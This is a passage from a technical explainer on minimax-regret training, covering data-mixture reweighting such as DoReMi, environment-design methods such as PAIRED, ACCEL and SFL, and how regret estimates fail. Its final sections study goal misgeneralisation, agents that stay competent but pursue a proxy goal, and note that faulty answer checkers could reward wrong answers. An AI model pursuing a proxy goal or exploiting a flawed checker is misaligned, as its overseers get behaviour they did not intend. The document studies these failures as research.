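The regrets so far are measured on the training data. Agarwal and Zhang also bound the regret under the true distributions. They assume a finite list of test distributions, each reweighting the training distribution by a factor of at most B. Allowing an adversary to always pick an environment that makes up 1% of the training data requires B = 100.

For losses between 0 and 1 that change smoothly with the prediction, the trained model's highest regret is provably within order B/√n of the lowest possible, with high probability, where n is the number of training examples. This leaves out factors for the size of the model class and of the list. With a million examples and B = 100, B/√n is 0.1. The full theorem gives a tighter bound because it depends on the average squared weight, which is at most B. Its main term is then √(B/n), or 0.01. An environment with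 1% of the million examples has 10,000, and 1/√10,000 is also 0.01, so the bound is about what we would expect from that environment's own data.

The error can shrink much faster, like B/n, if the loss is the squared error and the class is convex, meaning that averaging the predictions of two models in the class gives another model in the class. In the example, B/n is 0.0001. However, if even the best model's highest regret r is above zero, the bound has an extra term of order √(r·B/n), which is 0.002 for r = 0.04.

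Regret compares two models on the same examples, so much of the label noise cancels, an advantage DRO doesn't have. Agarwal and Zhang give a case with only two distributions and B = 2 in which DRO's highest risk approaches its best possible value no faster than √(ln n/n), even with squared loss and a convex class.

They also propose a rescaled variant for lists where some distributions are much harder to estimate than others. In the basic method, the error term for every distribution depends on the hardest one. The variant divides each regret by a scale before finding the highest. For squared loss, this scale is the distribution's own B. If one distribution has B = 2, another has B = 100, and the same model is best for both, the error term for the first falls from order 100/n to order 2/n.

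The rescaling is less attractive when no model is good everywhere. A regret of 0.01 in the first environment then counts as much as a regret of 0.5 in the second, so the designer could end up with a model that does badly in the rarer environment, which is the one an adversary would pick.

### Faster methods

The loop is expensive because each round needs a complete ERM run. Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds to make the error from stopping early as small as the error from sampling, which for 10,000 examples means 100 million runs. (About n rounds are enough for the slower bound.)

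Later researchers call the same objective minimax excess risk optimisation, to avoid confusion with cumulative regret. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replace the ERM runs with small steps. Their program keeps one model for each environment, plus a shared model. In each round, it

1. draws one example from each environment
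2. adjusts each separate model slightly to reduce the loss in its own environment
3. adjusts the shared model slightly to reduce the weighted loss
4. updates the weights, using the separate models' losses as benchmarks.

The benchmarks are poor at first but improve during training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the total error still shrinks at a rate of √(ln m/t) after t rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and the program can stop at any time.

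They tested this on income data for 48,842 people, divided into six groups by race and gender. Their method brought the highest regret down to 0.03 in 20.4 seconds, compared with 141.6 seconds for Agarwal and Zhang's. It was 5.7 times as fast on artificial data from six distributions, each with between 5% and 30% of the labels flipped. Group DRO did better on the two noisiest distributions and minimax regret did better on the other four, as expected from the earlier noise example.

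Zhang and colleagues also developed a version for environments with different amounts of data. In the basic version, the smallest environment limits accuracy in all of them. The new version rescales the regrets so that larger environments benefit from their extra examples.

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for a fixed data set that reaches high accuracy with less computation. Making the error ten times smaller takes this method about ten times as much computation, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about 100 times for earlier methods. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Gu and Xu, 2024) gives a method that needs only the values of the losses, not their gradients.

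The speed guarantees for the small-step methods assume that the risks are convex in the model's parameters. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the evidence for using regret weights with them has to come from experiments.

### DoReMi

The best-known experiment is about language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers train them on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and must decide how much of each to include. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) chooses the mixture with a version of the regret loop, in three steps.

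1. Train a small reference model in the usual way on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, while updating the weights of the sources. A source gains weight when the proxy's loss there exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the weights over the whole of step 2, and train a large model on a mixture in those proportions.

The large model learns by ordinary ERM on the new mixture, and the developers discard the proxy. The proxy takes one small training step after each weight update, so the method doesn't need repeated ERM runs. After each update, the program combines 99.9% of the new weights with 0.1% of equal weights, so no source's weight can fall to zero.

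Xie and colleagues used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters, and the large model had 8 billion. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Compared with a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, the new model

- answered 6.5 percentage points more questions correctly, on average over five tests
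- reached the old model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000
- had a lower loss on all 22 sources.

The highest loss per token on any source fell from 1.71 to 1.46, so an adversary choosing among these sources could not have driven the new model's loss as high. This is some evidence of robustness, although Xie and colleagues mainly wanted to make training more efficient and did not test the model against an adversary.

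The lower loss on every source is surprising because DoReMi greatly reduced the weight of some sources. The share of one collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of medical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that learning from the sources in between also improves it on the others.

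Updating the weights with only one term of the difference, either the proxy's loss or the negative of the reference model's loss, worked less well than using the full difference.

Unlike the regret loop, DoReMi compares the proxy with one reference model for all sources, instead of with the best model for each. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a simplified version of their own objective that avoids training a separate model for every source. A designer with hundreds of sources may have little choice, but the difference in losses between the proxy and the reference model is then no longer the regret.

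Second, DoReMi sets each token's difference to zero if it is negative, then averages. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of the tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half. The average difference is zero, but DoReMi's average is 0.25. A source can therefore gain weight just because the two models make different mistakes on it.

The size of the proxy also affected the weights. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, a different collection of web pages gained the most weight. This proxy did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources, yet its weights still improved the 8-billion-parameter model, though less than the smaller proxy's weights did. Weights can evidently be useful without being close to the solution of the game.

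### Later tests of DoReMi

Other researchers have had less success with DoReMi. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training sets, compared several methods using models with 8 billion parameters. On English text, DoReMi's average score across a set of standard tests was 65.6, compared with 65.9 for weights chosen by hand and 67.1 for UniMax, which makes the weights as equal as it can while limiting how often the model sees the same text. DoReMi also came last on multilingual text. For code, it put over 80% of the weight on one programming language and left too little for the other 42, so the researchers didn't train a model on that mixture.

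In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared mixing methods on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which rises with the loss per token. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat giving every source the same weight, and the worst result was 6.9 points higher than with equal weights.

They trace this to each method's assumptions about how training on one source affects the others. DoReMi's update treats each source separately, as if training on books reduced the loss only on books. Their method, Aioli, estimates the effects between sources during training. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average. This comparison is a little unfair to DoReMi, because it averages over sources, while DoReMi optimises for the worst one. But language model developers usually care about the average too.

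The choice of reference model can matter more than the choice of method. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) reports results for two versions of DoReMi, one whose reference model learned from sources in proportion to their size and one whose reference model learned from them equally. These were the losses per token at the largest training budget:

| Mixture | Mathematics problems | Programming problems |
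|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, equal reference | 2.42 | 3.74 |
| DoReMi, proportional reference | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| Mixture from the OLMo language models | 1.18 | 1.02 |

Xie and colleagues had seen a milder form of this. On a second data set, DoReMi did no better than equal weights when its reference model was trained on equal weights. They then trained a new reference model on the weights from the first round and ran DoReMi again. The weights from the second round performed as well as weights that other developers had tuned on the test tasks.

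Many successors to DoReMi do not use regret. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) changes the mixture while the final model trains and favours sources with a high loss, without subtracting a benchmark. RegMix trains small models on many mixtures and fits a regression to predict which mixture will work best. Papers on new methods still often compare them with DoReMi, as *SampleMix* (2025) and *GEM* (2026) do.

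The clearest recent support for regret weights comes from work on robots that learn to imitate human demonstrations. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) applied DoReMi's recipe to 9,500 recordings from seven domains, such as opening doors and stacking cups. Its reference and proxy models had 15 million trainable parameters. It also added an entropy term that rewards the adversary for spreading its weight across domains. If the regrets stayed fixed, *ProMix*'s setting for this term would make the weights in the first table settle at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93 instead of moving entirely to C.

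| Weights | Average success | Success in the worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount of data | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Chosen by hand | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix, an earlier version of DoReMi for robots | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% |

Removing the reference model turns ProMix into a form of group DRO. The average score then falls by 3.8 points and the worst domain's score by 14.3, even though this version trained for 50% longer. This is the most direct evidence here that subtracting a benchmark helps. Without the entropy term, almost all the weight went to one domain, and the worst domain did worse than with equal weights. The average scores of ProMix and Re-Mix are too close to show which is better, but ProMix's search takes less computation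 for large models. For a robot model with 7 billion parameters, it took 11 hours of processor time, compared with 192 for Re-Mix.

The entropy term may explain why ProMix succeeded where DoReMi often failed, or the reason may be that noise differs more between robot domains than between sources of text. The experiments don't settle this.

### Where regret weights go wrong

A poor reference model gives inaccurate regrets. Sima and colleagues use two domains to show how a reference helps. In domain A, the reference model and the proxy both have a loss of 0.90, the lowest that noise allows. In domain B, the reference model's loss is 0.50 and the proxy's is 0.60. The proxy's regret is therefore 0 in A and 0.10 in B, so the weight rightly moves to B.

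In their example, a loss of 0.20 is achievable in B, so the proxy's true regret there is 0.40, but the method measures only 0.10. Once the proxy's loss falls to 0.50, the measured regret is zero, although 0.30 of avoidable loss remains. If the reference model's loss in B had been 0.70, the measured regret would have been −0.10, and weight would have moved from B to A. Sima and colleagues warn that when the reference model fails badly in a domain, the entropy term reduces the damage but doesn't remove it.

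Training a separate benchmark model for each environment avoids this problem, but in a small environment the benchmark can fit noise and make regret look too high. Suppose an environment has 20 messages with coin-toss labels, so every filter's true error rate is 50%. Among 1,000 filters, the luckiest will typically get only about three of the 20 wrong. The benchmark is then 15%, and an ordinary filter appears to have a regret of 0.35 when its true regret is zero. The loop then gives more and more weight to noise, which subtracting the benchmark was supposed to prevent. With 2,000 messages, the benchmark would be about 46% and the false regret only about 0.04.

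Testing the benchmark model on fresh data removes this bias, but small environments have little data to spare. In one comparison on unequal groups, Zhang and colleagues left out the income data because they could not estimate the lowest achievable risks accurately enough. The training groups in that data ranged from 364 to 26,656 people.

Giving a small environment a large weight also encourages the model to memorise its few examples. A very large network may memorise all the training data and reach zero training loss in every environment. The benchmarks are then zero too, so every measured regret is zero and the weights stop changing, however badly the network does on new cases. Measuring regret on held-out data would at least reveal the problem.

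Reweighting cannot add cases that are missing from the data, because the update only multiplies the weights of existing cases. A designer preparing for an adversary who can build new cases has to collect more data or, if the agent trains in simulation, generate new environments.

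## How are high-regret environments found for an agent that learns by acting?

A program can generate unlimited environments in a simulator, so the difficulty is finding those where the agent has high regret. The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into an action or a probability for each action. Its return is the total reward it collects in one run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and a training program adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Since higher returns are better, regret is now the best achievable return in an environment minus the agent's average return there.

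A common test is a maze in which the agent sees only the few squares in front of it. It receives a single reward, for reaching the goal, of

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The simulator leaves open where the walls, the goal and the start go. These are its free parameters, and each way of setting them gives one environment.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced unsupervised environment design (UED), the problem of automatically setting an environment's free parameters to suit the current policy. We can treat it as a game between the agent and an environment designer, which many papers call the teacher. The agent tries to raise its return, and the teacher picks the environments with the highest score. If every environment has the same score, the teacher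 picks at random, which is domain randomisation.

### Why the teacher should not minimise the return

A teacher could look for the environments where the agent's return is lowest, as DRO looks for the highest loss. Consider three mazes with a step limit of 270:

| Maze | Best return | Agent's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable in 30 steps, but the agent usually gets lost | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
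| Solvable in 30 steps, and the agent always does so | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A teacher that maximises regret picks the second maze, whereas one that minimises the return picks the first, where there is nothing to learn. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem when a return-minimising teacher could push the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the teacher could push as hard as the robot, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

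They also prove that, under two conditions, a policy that satisfies the minimax regret criterion solves every solvable environment.

- Some single policy solves every solvable environment.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns among successes, and larger than the spread among failures.

The policy in the first condition has regret below the gap in every environment. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret of at least the gap there, so it can't be the minimax regret policy.

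The maze reward above does not meet the second condition. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, so the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. If the best possible return in a very long maze is 0.15, failing there causes a regret of only 0.15, and a minimax-regret policy may fail that maze if this allows it to take faster routes in others.

### PAIRED

The teacher needs the best achievable return to compute regret, but that return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), estimates it using the return of a second agent, called the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent the human designer wants to train.

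1. The teacher, a neural network, builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the walls one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower this number, and the antagonist and the teacher to raise it.

In an unsolvable maze both agents get zero, so the teacher gains nothing by building one. It gains most from easy mazes that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist can't yet solve, because faster solutions earn higher returns. If the protagonist fails in two mazes and the antagonist's returns are 0.9 and 0.5, the teacher scores higher for the first maze. As the protagonist learns the easy mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones.

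Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for return-minimising training and 0% for domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two methods never succeeded. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but domain randomisation, which places walls at random, clearly did not prepare agents for long corridors.

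In PAIRED, the protagonist's policy is guaranteed to be a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The players must be at an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the antagonist and teacher must also be unable to do better by changing their strategies together. The second condition lets us treat the antagonist and teacher as one player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

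Without the second requirement, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. Suppose some mazes have a locked door and a key, and neither agent has learned to use keys. If the teacher builds mazes that require the key, both agents fail and the estimated regret is zero. If it doesn't, the antagonist has no chance to learn to use keys. Neither the teacher nor the antagonist gains by changing alone, so this can be an equilibrium even though the protagonist's true regret in those mazes is high. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that PAIRED did extremely poorly on mazes with keys, and give the same explanation.

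### Robust prioritised level replay

A PAIRED teacher may place dozens of walls before it receives one score, so it is hard to work out which placements helped. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) avoids training a teacher. Its method, robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), searches random environments and stores the best ones in a buffer. In each round, it chooses at random between two actions.

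- **Explore.** Generate a random environment, run the agent in it without training, and estimate the regret. Add the environment to the buffer if its score is high enough.
- **Replay.** Pick an environment from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those whose scores are old. Run the agent, train it on the result, and update the score.

The original version, PLR, also trained the agent on the random environments. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the highest regret can then exceed its minimum by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns, where p is the share of training on replayed environments. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Training only on replayed environments makes p = 1 and reduces the bound to zero.

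In a car-racing simulator, robust PLR did better than PLR on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, although it trained on only half the data it collected. PAIRED did badly there because its teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. In mazes, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED after 3 billion.

### ACCEL

Random search becomes less effective as environments get larger, because randomly placed walls are less likely to form a useful maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds level editing to robust PLR, in an algorithm called Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL).

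1. Start with simple environments, such as empty rooms.
2. Replay a high-regret environment from the buffer and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited version without training, and keep that version if its estimated regret is high.

This relies on the assumption that small edits usually change regret only a little. But one extra wall may cut off the goal and reduce the regret from 0.7 to 0, in which case the algorithm discards the edited maze and tries others.

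ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time on 51-by-51 mazes, which were far larger than those in training. Robust PLR's agents succeeded 25% of the time, and all the other methods failed. A two-legged walker trained with ACCEL succeeded in 12% of attempts on simulated terrain with high stumps, wide pits and rough ground, compared with 1% for one trained with robust PLR. Starting with simple environments mattered more for the walker than for the mazes, which could be a limitation because some tasks have no obvious simplest version.

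### Why training may not reach an equilibrium

The minimax regret guarantees for Robust PLR and ACCEL also hold only at equilibrium and with exact regret. A small game shows why simultaneous training may never reach equilibrium. One player chooses x to minimise x·y, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps at the same time with step size η, each round multiplies the squared distance of (x, y) from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so they spiral away from it.

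Suppose we subtract y²/4 from the payoff, which penalises extreme values of y. With a step size of 0.1, the distance now shrinks by about 2% per round on average. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea. Its teacher assigns weights to a finite list of environments, as in the loop for fixed data sets, rather than building them. The teacher's objective includes a bonus for spreading the weights, which provides the necessary curvature. If the teacher learns much faster than the agent, training provably reaches a point where neither can improve noticeably through small changes.

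This still falls short of minimax regret, since a very different policy might have much lower regret. The proof also requires the score to be the exact regret or the negative return. Monette and colleagues break some of the proof's assumptions in their practical version because doing so improves performance. That version outperformed earlier methods in two of three test environments.

### How the regret estimates go wrong

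Some methods compute the best return directly. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm called FARR trains a separate policy for each environment it scores, which takes a lot of computation if learning takes many attempts. Robust PLR and ACCEL use estimates that need less computation, based on the agent's value function, a learned prediction of the return from the current point onwards.

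- Positive value loss (PVL) measures how much better the agent does than its value function predicted. It sets negative differences to zero and averages over the steps of the run.
- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the environment, subtracts the predicted return at each step, and averages.

Three mazes with a best return of 0.9 show how these estimates can fail. For simplicity, the prediction stays the same throughout each run. (The last column shows learnability, an alternative score.)

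| Maze | Predicted return | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always succeeds but predicts a low return | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Agent succeeds half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Agent has never succeeded | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PVL gives the highest rank to the maze that the agent has already mastered. Both estimates are zero for the maze with the highest regret, because the agent has never seen evidence that this maze can be solved.

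Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar pattern in practice. They ran a trained agent on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation environments, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. Accurate regret estimates should fall as success rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL was so noisy that it often ranked mastered environments as highly as those the agent could still learn from. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is inaccurate because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. In settings simple enough to compute the true regret, selecting environments by it worked well, so the estimates seem to be the problem.

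### Selecting environments by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose to select environments by learnability instead. If the agent succeeds with probability p, learnability is

p(1 − p).

The factor p is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it can still improve. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows with its default settings.

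1. Run the agent on 5,000 random environments and estimate p for each.
2. Keep the 1,000 with the highest learnability.
3. Train for 50 updates, drawing half of the environments from this set and half at random.
4. Return to step 1.

SFL needs many extra runs, but these are quick in a fast simulator. It outperformed domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in all four domains tested, including two in which Rutherford and colleagues gave it about as much computing time as ACCEL.

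They also introduced a stricter test. They sample 10,000 solvable environments, find the small percentage where the agent does worst, and run it there again so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't distort the result. The agent's average success in the worst 1% is the lowest average that an adversary with B = 100 could force by reweighting the random environments. SFL did best on this test too. But because the test uses a random sample, it can miss rare environments that an adversary could build.

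Learnability also has no minimax regret guarantee. It is zero for a solvable maze where the agent always fails, although the regret there is high. The original formula, p(1 − p), applies only when each run either succeeds or fails. Because this formula equals the variance of the outcome, Monette and colleagues use the variance of the returns for other tasks.

### When learning stalls

Even exact regret can lead the teacher to environments where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and going to the other end gives −1. Guessing at random gives an average return of 0, while the best policy for each goal position goes to the goal and gets 1, so guessing has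 a regret of 1 in both cases.

A regret-maximising teacher may also be able to choose ordinary mazes, where regret is at most 0.9. Once the agent guesses at random in the T-mazes, the teacher picks only T-mazes. The agent may still be poor at ordinary mazes, but its highest regret is already as low as possible, so it satisfies the minimax regret criterion. As with ex-post regret, the problem arises because the benchmark uses information the agent lacks.

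Selecting by learnability doesn't solve this either. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so these mazes have the highest possible learnability. SFL would at least keep training the agent on ordinary mazes, because it draws half of its environments at random.

Beukman and colleagues propose to solve a series of games instead of one.

1. Train the agent and a regret-maximising teacher until they reach an equilibrium.
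2. Set aside the environments that the teacher used, and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them.
3. Let the teacher choose among the remaining environments, and train the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until no environments remain.

The agent's behaviour in the environments set aside is fixed, so its regret there cannot change. Its highest regret in the others cannot rise, because it could always keep its old policy. The result is still a minimax regret policy, and usually a better one. However, if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze at first, the agent has to make the same guess in both.

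They tested an approximate version, called ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. The teacher chooses whether to show the agent which one. If it doesn't, the rewards for right and wrong pulls change from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10, so even the best guess has a regret of about 19.7. Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. With ReMiDi, the agent learned to guess when the answer was hidden and to pull the correct lever every time when it was shown. In a similar test with a simulated four-legged robot, the average return was −50 for robust PLR and 257 for ReMiDi.

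Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stalling, which they note has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. They suggest that inaccurate regret estimates may have helped prevent it. When they let the teacher blindfold the agent, robust PLR trained almost only on blindfolded runs but still solved many test mazes. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise in which environments. The simulators in these tests could compute this exactly, but a more complex one might not be able to.

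### Newer estimates and their results

Mead and colleagues developed a regret estimate called maximised negative advantage (MNA), based on how far a run has fallen from its most promising point. At each step, it adds the rewards so far to the predicted return from there on, then subtracts this sum from the highest one so far. For example, suppose the agent has collected no rewards, and its predicted return rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as it approaches the goal, then falls to 0.1 after a wrong turn. The difference is 0.7. The agent could have followed the same path to the best point and then continued as usual, so if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the best policy should achieve at least the highest sum. The full method averages these differences over many parts of the run.

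An unsolvable maze can also get a high score if the value function is too optimistic. MNA therefore gives a score of zero to every environment the agent has never solved, so it still misses solvable ones where the agent has always failed.

The same paper introduces a teacher called DEGen, which builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. This teacher gets a score at every step instead of one at the end. These are average success rates on test environments that people had designed:

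| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

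Choosing environments by a poor estimate of regret can work worse than choosing them at random. In mazes with a key, PLR with PVL reached 3%, while random choice reached 52%. MNA was the best estimate in both kinds of maze, but with ACCEL it did much worse than MaxMC in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better when most of the solvable random puzzles are already difficult. Learnability is not always better than estimated regret, as SFL reached only 2% in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible, which may have left SFL with few useful ones.

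DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the maze. When agents trained in 21 by 21 mazes with a key, DEGen reached 80%, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, all using MNA. All methods had the same number of agent updates, but a run on the smaller mazes took about 26 hours with DEGen, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well PLR and ACCEL would do with as much computing time as DEGen.

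*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds to PVL a second term that measures how badly a learned model predicts what the agent will see next. It also favours environments where training was followed by a drop in estimated regret on other environments. After 10,000 updates, the agents solved 70% of 12 test mazes on average. This fell to 60% without the prediction term and 50% without the term for effects on other environments. A possible weakness is that random events keep the prediction error high even when the agent already acts as well as it can.

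On the 51-by-51 mazes, *TRACED* reached 27% after 10,000 updates, and ACCEL reached 20% after 20,000. Both results varied by more than 20 points between runs, so the difference is weak evidence that *TRACED* is better. ACCEL's 20% is also far below the 53% that Parker-Holder and colleagues reported. Cho and colleagues collected data with half as many parallel workers, which may explain part of the gap.

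Other papers change how the teacher selects training environments. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) combines regret with novelty, measured by whether an environment leads the agent to situations and actions that earlier training did not cover. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects environments by learnability, and *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends UED to choosing the task and environment together.

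### Language-model agents

In principle, PAIRED's estimate also works for language models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) defines regret on a generated query as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so a query that neither can answer, or that both answer equally well, has zero regret.

The survey also lists several systems that generate training tasks for agents. Self-Challenging agents pair each task with a program that checks the result. Agent World Model builds environments around databases and corrects invalid parts. Environment Tuning gives agents corrective feedback and makes the tasks harder as they progress. ZeroGUI generates tasks from what is on a computer screen and judges success from screenshots. As the survey describes them, none of these systems selects tasks by regret, so they are evidence for automatic task generation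 in general rather than for regret-based selection.

Selecting tasks by regret could make errors in the checking program more harmful. If the program wrongly accepts an answer that only the antagonist gives, the task appears to have high regret, and the teacher would learn to produce more tasks with the same fault.

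## Does regret-based training stop an agent from learning the wrong goal?

Searching for high-regret environments may also reveal that a capable agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a designer trains a mouse to find cheese in simulated mazes, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and both habits earn almost the same reward. If the designer later moves the cheese, a mouse that learned to go to the corner will navigate there skilfully and ignore the cheese.

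Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in new environments but pursues a proxy goal that matched the intended goal only in training. A mouse that wandered around lost would have a different problem, a lack of skill. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in several games, including CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the course during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the researchers moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but ran to the end without collecting it.

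In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose regret-based training as a remedy. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A regret-maximising teacher should therefore keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese.

### Environments that separate the two goals

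Their theory sorts environments by whether they separate the true goal from the proxy.

- An environment does not separate the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other.
- An environment separates the goals by C if some policy that is best for the proxy earns over C less than the best possible return under the true goal.

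In their mazes, a mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps earns 0.999 to the power d − 1, which is 0.98 for 20 steps. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so if the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction, the maze separates the goals by any C below 0.98.

Let α be the share of separating environments in training and β their share in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the policy can see the whole environment, including the cheese. Real training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the theory assumes only that training gets within ε of the best value of its objective.

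### Why training on average return permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as successfully trained. The condition holds, for example, when α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01.

1. In 99.9% of training environments, the proxy policy is also best for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
2. In the other 0.1%, it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
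3. Its average return is therefore at most 0.001 below the best possible, well within the allowed 0.01.
4. In deployment, it loses more than C in each separating environment, and so more than βC on average. With β = 1 and C = 0.9, that is more than 0.9.

Training on average return can even prefer the wrong goal. Compare a mouse that always goes to the cheese but takes slightly too long with one that takes the shortest path to the corner:

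| Mouse | Regret with cheese in the corner | Regret with cheese elsewhere | Average regret in training | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, goes to the cheese | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fast, goes to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the same problem in self-driving cars that learn to imitate human drivers. A model can have a lower average loss than another because it predicts slightly better where people steer on a wide, empty road, even if it is much worse at avoiding rare hazards.

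Raising α above ε rules out a policy that fails completely in every separating environment, but not one that fails in some of them. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a policy can still fail completely in a tenth of the separating environments, and an adversary who has seen the policy would choose one of those environments.

### What a low highest regret guarantees

The second theorem covers policies whose highest regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Under every deployment distribution over the same environments, such a policy earns an average return within ε of the best possible.

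1. The policy can see which environment it is in, so a single policy can do the best thing in each of them. The lowest possible highest regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every environment.
3. Its regret under a deployment distribution is a weighted average of these regrets. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is at most ε, whatever the weights.

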